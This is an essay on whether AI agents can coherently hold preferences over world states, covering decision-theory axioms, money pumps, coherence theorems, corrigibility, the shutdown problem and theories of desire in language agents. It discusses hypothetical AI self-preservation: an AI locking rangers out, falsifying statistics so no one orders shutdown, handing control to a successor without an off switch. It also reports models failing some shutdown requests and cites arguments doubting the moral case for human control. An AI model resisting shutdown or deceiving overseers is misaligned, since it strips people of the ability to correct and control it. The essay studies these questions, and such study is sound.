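# Whether AI agents can coherently hold preferences over world states, and what follows for human control

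## What it means to prefer one state of the world to another

A preference over states of the world is a preference about how things turn out. For example, someone might want a language to survive, or a river to run clean long after their own death. Decision theory, the study of how an agent's wants and beliefs should fit together and guide its choices, can describe such preferences exactly. They matter to AI safety researchers because a machine that cares how the world ends up may have a reason to stop people from altering it or switching it off. It seems to have no such reason if it cares only about doing as people ask.

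Suppose a forestry service puts an AI in charge of protecting a forest. The AI can direct drones and ranger patrols, order controlled burns, and read weekly monitoring reports. It might want the trees to be standing in fifty years, want the reports to show healthy trees, or want to follow the service's instructions whatever they do to the trees. It might also want all three to some degree. In an ordinary week, nobody could tell which of these it wanted, because healthy trees produce good reports and the service asks for healthy trees. Its behavior would depend on which it wanted if a broken sensor kept reporting healthy trees on burnt ground, or if the service decided to sell the eastern half of the forest for timber.

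The forest AI is an agent if an observer can explain its choices of action by what it wants and believes. This is a minimal definition, which leaves open whether the AI has anything like an inner life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) reserves the word "agent" for entities, usually people, that can deliberate and act. It also reports that most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, and not just a pattern in them.

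A world state is a complete description of how things are at one time. A trajectory is a whole course of events, including the agent's own actions. An outcome preference ranks plans only by the world state after they are finished. A process preference also depends on the trajectory, such as how the result comes about, who decides, or what the agent does. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made essentially this distinction in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), adding that the central cases of outcome preference concern the world long after the plan is over.

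Two plans with the same ending show the difference. Under one, the rangers run the forest for fifty years and the AI advises them. Under the other, the AI locks the rangers out in the first year, manages the forest alone, and returns control in the forty-ninth, with exactly the same trees standing. Byrnes contrasts "the humans will ultimately wind up in control", which is true of both plans, with "the humans will remain in control", which is true only of the first. An agent that has preferences only over outcomes must be indifferent between the plans if their end states match exactly. But a complete description of year fifty includes the rangers' memories and the logs of the lock-out, so an outcome preference could count against the lock-out because of the traces it leaves. An agent could also satisfy that preference by erasing the traces.

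A preference for following instructions is about process. Preferences about reports are harder to classify. An AI that wants the final report to look good ranks plans by the end state, but only by a tiny part of it, its own inbox. An AI that wants as many good reports as possible over the fifty years ranks plans by the trajectory. A faked sensor feed would satisfy either AI as well as a living forest would. Whether a preference is about the forest or the agent's own inputs is therefore a separate question from which moments it covers.

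Process preferences are also harder to write down in the formats engineers commonly use. Many learning systems receive a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that such rewards cannot express preferences that extend over time. For example, a reward of this kind cannot express "Consult the rangers before each burn" unless the designers build a record of past consultations into the state.

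### Preferences over gambles

The forest AI cannot pick an outcome directly. It picks a plan, and the plan leads to various outcomes with various probabilities. Decision theorists call a gamble of this kind a lottery. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions, or axioms, under which an agent's preferences over lotteries behave like the maximisation of a single number. There are four of them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's presentation:

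- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them, so no pair is left unranked.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change how the agent ranks them.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B in the agent's eyes.

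An agent meets all four conditions if and only if it has a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome such that the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Preferences are coherent when a utility function can represent them.

A fire could destroy all of the forest, half of it, or none of it. We assign the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The utility of the middle outcome depends on which gamble between the best and the worst the AI finds exactly as good as keeping half the forest for certain. If that gamble has a three-quarters chance of saving everything and a one-quarter chance of losing everything, then keeping half the forest has a utility of ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.75.

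Now the AI has to choose between two plans. Cutting firebreaks gives a 50% chance of saving the whole forest, a 40% chance of saving half and a 10% chance of losing it all. A large controlled burn gives a 78% chance of saving everything and a 22% chance of losing everything.

| Plan | Expected utility | Expected share of forest saved |
|---|---|---|
| Firebreaks | 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.80 | 70% |
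| Controlled burn | 0.78 × 1 + 0.22 × 0 = 0.78 | 78% |

The AI is cautious, so it cuts firebreaks although the burn would save more trees on average. Its utilities represent how it trades one outcome against another under risk, and it values half a forest at three-quarters of a whole one. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary. If the utilities are 1, 4 and 5 instead of 0, 0.75 and 1, the firebreaks score 4.20 and the burn scores 4.12, so the AI still chooses the firebreaks.

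Critics have attacked each of the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions completeness by asking whether an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. The forest AI might likewise have no ranking between saving the oldest oaks and saving the only colony of a rare beetle. Such a gap differs from indifference. If the AI were indifferent, adding one healthy sapling to the oaks would make it prefer saving them, whereas an AI with a gap might still have no preference.

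In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a puzzle that challenges independence. One ticket is drawn from a hundred. Many people would take a certain $2,400 over a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the gamble. In both cases the 66 tickets pay the same whichever option a person picks, so by independence changing them should not affect the choice. People who choose this way do not seem foolish, and no utility function over the dollar amounts represents their choices.

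The best-known defence of transitivity is that an agent who violates it is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that the agent would accept one by one but that would leave it worse off by its own standards. How widely such arguments apply is a large, separate question.

None of the axioms limits what an outcome may contain. "The forest stands in fifty years" can be an outcome, and so can "the forest stands in fifty years and the rangers approved every burn". An agent with process preferences can therefore be coherent, as long as its outcomes are described in enough detail to include the process. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences, "states of the world" are instead things the agent cannot control and is unsure about, such as tomorrow's weather.

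### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

Suppose the forestry service decides that its AI is wrong about controlled burns, and wants to retrain it or turn it off. An agent that lets its overseers do this, and neither resists nor manipulates them, is corrigible. The standard account comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. They required at least four things of a corrigible system:

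1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

An AI that shuts down on command can still fail most of the items on this list. It might have falsified the burn statistics so that no one would give the command, noticed that the cable to the off switch was cut and told no one, or given control of its drones to a second program that has no off switch.

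Because corrigibility covers so much, Soares and colleagues studied a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. They looked for a utility function that would make the agent shut down when someone pressed the button, give it no incentive to cause or prevent the press, let it build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise have it pursue its ordinary goal. None of the functions they tried met all of these requirements.

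The ban on causing the button to be pressed matters because an agent that gets more utility from being off than from working has a reason to get itself turned off. If it cannot reach the button, it may do harm until somebody presses it. A forest AI, for example, might start fires.

The utility function in *Corrigibility* takes as input the agent's first action, what it then observes, and its second action, which together make up the entire history of the three-step model. Byrnes had described this line of research as a search for a utility function over future states, but accepted a commenter's correction on this point. So even the founding work on the subject was not confined to preferences over outcomes in the strict sense.

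The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since stated the shutdown problem more briefly. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates his version as the problem of designing agents that shut down when a button is pressed, do not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue goals competently. Without the competence requirement the problem would be trivial, since a forest AI that does nothing is easy to turn off. Thorstad's own version drops the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it. That is reasonable for an agent that wants to prevent the catastrophe, but it does not remove the worry about an agent that wants to be off. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested present systems by sending 63,000 shutdown requests to seven models in the middle of computing tasks,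 with a way to check that each request was genuine. The models failed to comply with between 0.8% and 3.6% of the requests, depending on the set of tasks.

Human control is broader than corrigibility. It means people's continuing ability to correct, stop or replace AI systems and to decide the direction of the future. If a forest AI is corrigible, the service can overrule it. But whether people in general still decide what happens to forests also depends, among other things, on who runs the service and how many of its decisions they have handed to machines.

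### Coherence, possession and entitlement

People often conflate three questions when they argue about AI and outcomes: whether preferences over outcomes are coherent, whether an AI system can or does have them, and whether anyone is entitled to act on them.

Coherence concerns the structure of an agent's preferences, so a coherent agent need not care about future states of the world. Even if a capable AI will be coherent and a coherent agent maximises utility, it does not follow that the forest AI will care about the forest in fifty years, because its utility may attach to trajectories, meaning how events unfold over time. Byrnes cites the AI researcher Rohin Shah's stronger point that if an agent's preferences may range over whole histories of the universe, then any behaviour is optimal for some such preferences.

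We can only find out what the forest AI wants by examining the AI itself. Its preferences could be about the trees and still be incoherent. The people in Allais's puzzle care about money, even though no utility function over dollar amounts fits their choices. Similarly, an AI that cannot rank the oaks against the beetles might still resist the timber sale to save both.

Whether an agent is entitled to act on a preference is a moral question that the axioms do not settle. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress that expected utility theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable; an arsonist can satisfy all four axioms. A wish can be sincere, and even deserve some moral weight, without giving its owner the right to act on it over other people's objections. A retired ranger may care about the forest more than anyone alive and still have no right to take control of it. Likewise, if the service's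 managers want the forest to look a certain way two hundred years from now, when none of them will be there to see it, they need to explain why their wish should decide the matter.

### The main views on human control

Writers on advanced AI have drawn very different conclusions about human control, but some of their views are compatible because the writers are often answering different questions.

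One view is that an AI's preferences over outcomes make human control necessary. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that for an AI that values truth, for example, keeping humans around would score far below the best option on any concrete measure of truth. Byrnes, in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), expects future AIs to put their preferences about the future first unless someone designs a mechanism to prevent it.

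Others think that developers can build agents whose preferences do not conflict with human control. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, so that they ignore how likely they are to be shut down at any given time. Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025) that developers need not build AIs with long-term goals that people would be happy to see pursued to the extreme.

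A third group doubts that human control has the moral justification it needs. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Matthew Barnett observes that utilitarianism, which says the right act is the one that produces the most welfare or satisfies the most preferences, does not usually favour human preferences. In *The standard case for delaying AI* (2025), Barnett adds that a civilisation under AI control could still contain a great deal of value. The essay *It's OK to be biased towards humans* replies that people may favour their own kind without first proving that AIs lack some human-like property.

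## Whether rationality pushes capable agents toward coherent preferences over outcomes

Many AI safety researchers have expected capable AI systems to maximise expected utility, whatever their designers intended. They reason that any other way of choosing wastes things the system values, which a capable system would not do. If they are right, we already know something about the preferences of AI systems that have not been built yet. The best-known statement of this reasoning is Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

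### The money pump

Yudkowsky imagines a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The waiter is about to serve a mushroom slice and offers three swaps in turn. Only the first swap costs money in Yudkowsky's version, while Byrnes's retelling in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* charges a cent for each.

| Swap | Why the diner accepts | Total paid if only the first swap costs a cent | Total paid if every swap costs a cent |
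|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom for pineapple | Prefers pineapple to mushroom | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| Pineapple for onion | Prefers onion to pineapple | 1 cent | 2 cents |
| Onion for mushroom | Prefers mushroom to onion | 1 cent | 3 cents |

The diner is back to a mushroom slice but has less money, and with the same preferences would make the same swaps again. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy because keeping the first slice is strictly better. He does not conclude that anyone should prefer pineapple to mushroom. A diner with any of the six tie-free rankings of the three toppings would refuse at least one of the swaps.

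An agent with circular preferences can lose resources even if nobody is scheming to exploit it. Yudkowsky borrows an example from Steve Omohundro, who made an early version of the argument. Someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides.

The same reasoning applies to how much of one thing an agent gives up for another. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades all eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, three fewer apples than she started with. She gave four apples for each orange she got but accepted only two or three for each orange she gave up, so no single exchange rate explains her trades. If she prefers more fruit to less, she would have done better not to trade.

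Yudkowsky also constructs a money pump that exploits people who violate independence in the way Allais described. Most people prefer a certain $1,000,000 to a 90% chance of $5,000,000, yet prefer a 45% chance of $5,000,000 to a 50% chance of $1,000,000. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m), and the second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), or equivalently 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m). No utility function over money can satisfy both conditions.

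To exploit such a person, we set a switch to "safe" and announce a coin toss. On heads, the person wins nothing. On tails, they win a million if the switch points to "safe", or get a 90% chance of five million if it points to "risky". Before the toss, they compare a 50% chance of one million with a 45% chance of five million, so they pay a cent to move the switch to "risky". If the coin lands tails, they compare a certain million with a 90% chance of five million, so they pay another cent to move the switch back, which leaves them two cents poorer with the switch where it started.

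### From avoiding waste to maximising expected utility

Each of these examples concerns one kind of mistake. To conclude that capable agents maximise expected utility, we need premises that cover every way of failing to do so. Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, a philosophy paper from Oxford, lays out the reasoning roughly like this:

1. If an agent's preferences violate any of the four axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), someone can offer it a series of trades that it will accept and that guarantees it a loss.
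2. Advanced AI systems will not accept such trades, because doing so is incompetent and a great deal of work will go into making these systems competent.
3. So advanced AI systems will satisfy the axioms.
4. Any agent that satisfies the axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility.

The last step is a mathematical theorem, which Bales accepts. The theorem is only about behaviour, so the forest AI could run on a messy set of rules that contain no utilities and still choose as if it had them. Bales rejects both premises that lead up to the theorem. He also doubts that the conclusion, if true, would help us predict what an AI will do.

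This outline leaves out some of Yudkowsky's qualifications. He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He argues instead that a powerful AI will look coherent to people, who would be unable to spot its remaining mistakes. He also says in a footnote that his examples are intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not mathematical proofs.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues that there are compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity. Suppose that the forest AI will accept no chance of losing the whole forest, however small. It will then pay a penny to remove a 10% risk, a penny to remove a 1% risk, a penny to remove a 0.01% risk, and so on without end. This may be foolish, but it does not guarantee a loss, because the AI gets a little safety for each penny. Bales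 adds that an AI might have respectable reasons for choosing this way, for example if it regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

I don't put much weight on this gap, and neither does Bales. Some models of choice do without continuity, although they constrain an agent's behaviour less. One can also assume continuity for simplicity, keeping in mind that it is an assumption.

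Independence is more contentious. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that an agent can drop it without becoming exploitable. In the switch game, a player could decide before the toss to move the switch to "risky" and leave it there. This player pays one cent for a gamble they preferred at the outset, then refuses to pay the second cent. But after the coin lands tails, they must stick to a plan they would now rather abandon. Other departures from expected utility may be harder to protect from exploitation. In *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* (2026), Adam Elga and Gustafsson argue that under very general conditions someone can money-pump any agent that likes or dislikes gambles with unknown odds.

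### The diner who likes to watch the waiter run

This argument assumes that the diner cares about pizza. Byrnes imagines a customer who has no preference about toppings and simply enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. This customer pays a cent for each of three trips. An onlooker would see exactly the trades in the table above, but the customer has wasted nothing, because they are, in Byrnes's words, "buying cheap entertainment" with their three cents.

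Whether the diner's behaviour is a mistake therefore depends on what they want. It is foolish if they want a particular slice at the end of the meal, but it succeeds if they want a particular kind of evening. Yudkowsky's argument assumes the diner has preferences about the slice, so it cannot show that a capable agent must have such preferences.

Rohin Shah made the general version of this point in 2018, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. For any creature, even one that lies on the ground and twitches, we can define a utility function over whole histories that assigns 1 if the creature does exactly what it in fact does in each situation, and 0 otherwise. The creature maximises this function perfectly, so saying that an AI maximises some utility function over histories rules out no behaviour.

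The trick also works with less peculiar preferences. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, a penny to trade the banana for a carrot, and a penny to trade the carrot for an apple. The agent ends up with an apple again and three fewer pennies, but its preferences are consistent if it prefers a banana to an apple at the first moment, a carrot to a banana at the second, and an apple to a carrot at the third, as a person might over the course of a meal. Each trade is then worth a penny to the agent.

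Yudkowsky states the assumption openly in at least one of his examples. Robert, a hospital administrator, has $100 million to spend. He can buy a liver transplant that costs $1 million and saves one child, Johnny, or hygiene training for nurses that costs $10,000 and saves an expected hundred lives. If Robert buys the liver and skips the training, he could have saved more people with the same money. So if he is saving as many lives as he can, he must behave as if he had a roughly consistent price for a life. Yudkowsky says the theorem requires him to suppose that Robert cares only about the number of lives saved, and not at all about money. But if Robert had promised Johnny's parents the operation and cares about keeping promises, buying the liver might not be a mistake by his own standards, even though he would save fewer lives.

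Stipulating that utility attaches to world states would exclude the twitching creature's utility function as written, but it would still allow a diner to keep paying for swaps. The evening leaves traces at closing time, just as the lock-out of the rangers did in year fifty, and the diner may want the waiter to end up with sore feet. To get useful predictions, we have to assume that the agent cares about fairly coarse features of the outcome, such as how many trees are standing or how much money is in the account.

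Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument "technically sound" but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Training could provide such a connection. Developers usually grade AI systems on results, so a system that spent its budget on making waiters run would get poor grades, and training would tend to remove that preference. On this view, the diner is possible but will rarely appear among systems trained to get things done.

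I think this is a good reply, but the argument now depends on a claim about how developers train AI rather than one about rationality, and developers could decide to train differently. Byrnes expects powerful AIs to care about the distant future, and even criticises people who think we can build one that never does. He and Yudkowsky disagree less about what such AIs will be like than about whether coherence is the reason to expect it.

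Bales argues that for expected utility theory to predict anything, we have to limit the utility functions an AI might have, and we need some basis for those limits. We could study current training methods and assume that future ones will resemble them, or argue that successful agents tend to have fairly simple goals. Bales suggests that knowing this much about an AI's goals may be more useful than the mathematics of expected utility.

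### An agent that leaves some options unranked

An AI that cares about outcomes might still not maximise expected utility. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes the claim that mathematicians have proved an agent must either act as an expected utility maximiser or be liable to pursue dominated strategies. AI safety writers had been making this claim for about fifteen years, but Thornley went through the theorems they cite and found that none of them proves it.

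- The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and similar theorems by Savage and by Bolker and Jeffrey, connect a set of axioms with the existence of a utility function. They have no bearing on what an agent loses if it violates the axioms.
- Dutch book arguments show that someone can sell a guaranteed loss to an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability. For example, a person who thinks a coin has a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails will give up an apple for a promise of 0.8 apples either way, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04. These arguments constrain what an agent believes and leave its preferences alone.
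- Cox's theorem, too, is only about degrees of belief.
- The complete class theorem, due to Abraham Wald, does concern dominated strategies. Yudkowsky points to it as the real argument for expected utility. But it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

An agent with incomplete preferences, meaning it leaves at least one pair of options unranked, has no utility function. Thornley also notes that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms (the one for continuity is of the weaker kind) all assume complete preferences, so they don't apply to such an agent.

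An agent that has to choose between two options can still have incomplete preferences. It can pick arbitrarily between options it has not ranked, as the forest AI might between the oaks and the beetles, without being indifferent between them.

Is there a money pump that punishes such gaps? The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested one in 1997. It involves three options, A, A-minus and B, where A-minus is slightly worse than A. The agent prefers A to A-minus, but has no preference between B and either of the others. In the forest, A might be saving the old oaks, A-minus saving the same oaks but losing one sapling nearby, and B saving the rare beetles. The AI's only fire crew is on its way to the oaks. The AI faces two choices, and knows about both from the start:

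1. It can leave the crew on course for the oaks and get A, or call the crew back and go on to the next choice.
2. If it has called the crew back, it can send them to the beetles and get B, or send them to the oaks after all. The delay will have cost a sapling, so it gets A-minus.

The AI does not prefer A to B, so it may call the crew back. It does not prefer B to A-minus, so it may then send the crew to the oaks. If it does both, it loses a sapling for nothing and ends up with A-minus, when it could have had A, which it prefers.

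But the AI's preferences don't force it to do both. The diner with circular tastes acted on a preference at every swap, whereas the forest AI only reaches A-minus if it happens to pick badly among options it has not ranked. Thornley proposes a rule that prevents this. An agent that has turned down an option should not later choose anything it likes less than that option. Once the AI has given up A, the rule forbids A-minus, so the crew goes to the beetles. This doesn't go against the AI's preferences, because it never preferred A-minus to B.

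Thornley proves that the rule never forces the agent to act against a preference, given that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows what choices are coming, and that it can predict what it will do when it gets to them. Suppose that an agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. This would force the agent to act against a preference only if Z were even worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X. The agent would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than X and taken X in the first place, so the situation never arises. An agent that did not know what choices were coming might still end up with A-minus, but Thornley would blame this on its ignorance rather than its preferences.

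A drawback of the rule is that the agent has to take its past choices into account. Offered B or A-minus, an AI that has just turned down A may take only B, while an AI with no such history may take either. This does not seem to me a serious defect in a machine that keeps logs, though some people find it odd that past choices should matter. A defender of completeness would need to explain what the agent loses by it. Thornley has since based a proposal for AI systems that do not resist shutdown on such gaps in preference.

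Bales questions Thornley's conclusion. He suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is to model how an AI behaves rather than to find out how it actually decides, though he leaves the matter open. He defines preferences by how an agent is disposed to choose, which makes it harder to say what a gap in those preferences would be.

One critic objected to the title of *There are no coherence theorems*, replying in the paper's discussion that the cited theorems are real theorems, that they concern a kind of coherence, and that completeness seems a reasonable requirement. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Coherence theorems* uses the term more loosely, for any result showing that an agent must be consistent in some way "or else penalty Y happens". Dutch book arguments and the complete class theorem fit that description.

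The critics have a point about the word, but the argument about AI depends on the strict claim. Each of the looser theorems rules out one kind of inconsistency under its own assumptions, but together they do not prove that an agent with incomplete preferences will waste anything. Thornley also did not invent the strict reading. The same discussion quotes a writer who says that any system that does not act like an expected utility maximiser "throws away resources in a pareto-suboptimal manner", meaning that it could have had more of something it values without losing anything else. Yudkowsky wrote that failing to be viewable as an expected utility agent "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies".

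### What it would cost an AI to be coherent

Even where a money pump works in theory, an AI might reasonably accept the risk. Bales compares what an AI would gain by making itself immune to money pumps with what it would have to give up.

How much an agent gains from making its preferences coherent depends on whether anyone will ever use a money pump against it. Suppose an AI has circular preferences about some rare mineral. To profit from them, a trader would have to know about them, want to take advantage, and have some of the mineral to offer. Chance events could also lead the AI round the circle, as in the case of the taxis, but these give it a reason to fix only the circles it is likely to meet. A determined adversary also has other methods. Fraudsters lie, investors profit from knowing more about the market, and states threaten each other with force. These methods work just as well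 against an agent with perfectly coherent preferences.

Bales identifies three costs:

- Time and computing power spent on tidying up an AI's preferences could have gone into something else, such as making it better at spotting fraud.
- Maximising expected utility over finely detailed descriptions of the world takes more computation than any machine could perform. An AI can get round this by approximating, or by describing the world more coarsely, but it then misses details that may matter.
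- An AI that designs its own successor may not want the successor to be coherent. Suppose that it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A coherent successor has to lack one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C. The successor would then pay to get A instead of C, although the AI that built it likes C better. From the builder's point of view, the successor would be paying to make things worse.

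Bales also offers some evidence from institutions. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when every director is consistent. Suppose that three directors rank three plans as follows:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

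Two members of a three-member board prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. If the board decides by majority vote, a supplier could in theory charge it to switch from Z to Y, then from Y to X, then from X back to Z. Boards still use majority voting, presumably because suppliers rarely get the chance to do this or because voting has other advantages. Elected governments can cycle between policies in a similar way as parties replace each other.

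Bales also cites the finding that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. This may be because more intelligent creatures notice more differences between situations and form preferences about them, which gives them more ways to be inconsistent.

Bales presents these comparisons only as suggestive. The comparison with boards seems to me the weaker one, because a board is a group of people who can notice that they keep returning to the same options and adjourn. His point that immunity brings limited benefits is more persuasive, but it applies less well to an AI that manages a large budget. Such an AI makes many trades, and small inconsistencies in how it values things could add up to large losses even without an adversary. Its owners would notice those losses and want to correct them.

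Bales ends up with the weaker prediction that development will tend to push AI systems toward behaving like agents that no one can money-pump, especially in situations they meet often or where someone is likely to try to money-pump them.

### How strong the pressure is

Some defenders of the coherence argument claim only that advanced AI faces pressure to become more coherent, not that it provably will. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concedes to Shah that coherence is consistent with any behaviour, but argues that there is still a "non-zero pressure" on advanced AI to become more coherent, and probably more goal-directed, provided that it already has some goals.

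Katja Grace, the page's main author, made the case at greater length in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She objects that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, when we should be asking what is probable. Every behaviour may be optimal for some conceivable agent, but some may be far more likely than others among agents that have been under pressure to stop wasting things.

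Grace also argues that a creature isn't coherent just because an observer can find a flattering explanation for its behaviour. Two couples might each be sitting in a parked car, one enjoying the view and the other stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, and we could say of either couple that they want to stay put. But we would expect the quarrelling couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off. In the same way, an agent whose internal preferences conflict has a reason to change, even if its behaviour so far would also suit an agent with no conflict.

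Grace applies this to a software assistant buying someone a gym membership. It agrees to a basic membership for $5 a week, then upgrades to $7 a week to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for evening-only access. Its owner now pays $1 a week more than for the basic membership and still cannot attend morning classes. Perhaps the assistant enjoys agreeing to things, in which case it has done well. But if it wants its owner to have a good membership and keep their money, and weighs these goals differently from one offer to the next, it is giving money away, and both it and its owner have a reason to change how it chooses.

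This pressure might lead an agent to revise its own preferences, lead its makers to revise them, or cause the agent to lose out to competitors that waste less. According to AI Impacts, an agent will probably revise its own preferences only if it can detect the inconsistency, the likely loss is big enough to matter, it sees the loss as a reason to become coherent, and it is able to change those preferences. These conditions may often fail. An agent could even reason that because each trade in the circle was good, losing the money must have been good too.

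Grace guesses that greater coherence would make an agent more goal-directed, even though the twitching creature is also coherent. An agent becoming more coherent usually starts from the preferences it already has and changes them as little as possible. For example, an agent that cannot decide whether to trade for red balls at rates between ten and fifteen blue balls each will more likely settle on a rate of twelve than come to want one exact sequence of trades. It will want much the same things as before and work against itself less often. This seems plausible to me for agents that begin with ordinary goals such as money or points.

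The argument requires that an agent have preferences distinct from its behaviour, and it is hard to say what these are. Grace is unsure what should count. We can ask people in a parked car what they want, but we cannot yet reliably identify most AI systems' preferences by looking inside them. If we can only infer an AI's preferences from its choices, we face Shah's problem again, because the same choices fit many different preferences. Testing how an AI would choose in a wide range of hypothetical situations helps narrow these down, and researchers have begun to run such tests on language models.

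Grace also concedes that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Evolution and culture have had hundreds of thousands of years to make people coherent, and people still choose inconsistently in Allais's puzzle. Developers can change an AI far more quickly than evolution changes a species, so AIs may become more coherent than people have. Nobody has shown that the pressure would lead an agent to fill every gap in its preferences. An agent that follows Thornley's rule avoids the loss and keeps the gap, and adopting the rule could well be a smaller change than filling the gap.

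The argument supports only a conditional claim. If an AI already cares about certain outcomes, and it or its makers can notice when it wastes resources it needs to achieve them, it will probably come to pursue those outcomes more consistently. For example, we can expect a capable forest AI not to use up its fuel sending the same crew back and forth between two fires. But its competence doesn't imply that it ranks every pair of things it might save, or that it cares more about the state of the trees in fifty years than about whether the rangers approve each burn.

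## Whether an AI system's preferences can be about the world

The coherence argument applies only to an AI that already cares about certain outcomes, and some people doubt that any AI system does. A sceptic can accept that the forest AI's files contain the sentence "keep the trees standing" and still deny that the AI wants to do so. Another might accept that the AI wants something, but think its wants can only concern its own inputs, such as receiving a report that the forest looks healthy.

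### What counts as a desire

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply the main philosophical theories of desire to language agents. A language agent combines a language model, which is a neural network trained to produce text, with a program that stores the agent's memories and turns the model's output into actions. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town of language agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each agent starts with a written backstory. The program records what the agent observes, prompts the model to pick out the important memories and draw conclusions from them, and then prompts it to plan the agent's day. One agent's backstory included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

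Dispositionalists think that to have a desire is to have certain tendencies. In the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, an agent desires something if it tends to act in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. It believes something if it tends to act in ways that would satisfy its desires if that thing and its other beliefs were true. Each definition relies on the other, so an observer has to work out an agent's beliefs and desires together. By this definition, the party planner seems to want a party, because its actions would tend to produce one if it was right about the town. But whether it wants one also depends on what it would have done in other circumstances. If the venue had closed, an agent that wanted a party would have looked for another venue.

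Some dispositionalists also require feelings. Eric Schwitzgebel counts conscious experiences among the dispositions that make up a belief, so a machine that feels nothing could be at most a borderline believer. According to the hedonic theory of desire, wanting something to be true means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true, so an unconscious machine would want nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that most theories of desire do not require consciousness, and that a person could act from duty without any pleasure.

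Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, think an agent has a desire if its behaviour makes sense as that of a rational agent with that desire. The planner's many conversations would have little in common without the goal of holding a party. Dennett adds that this kind of description must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would, so that thermometers are not credited with beliefs. Knowing that the planner is a program passing text to a neural network, for instance, does not help anyone predict whom it will invite next.

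Representationalists judge whether an agent has preferences by examining its internal states. Jerry Fodor required these states to have meaning, cause behaviour, and roughly fit everyday generalisations about belief and desire. The planner's memory contains an English sentence stating its goal, and that sentence affects what it does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents think in English. Their conclusion depends on counting the memory file as part of the agent.

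A language model on its own has no such file, so its desires, if any, must be somewhere in the network. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models meet key conditions of several theories of internal representation. But representing a forest is different from wanting one, and they treat dispositions to act separately.

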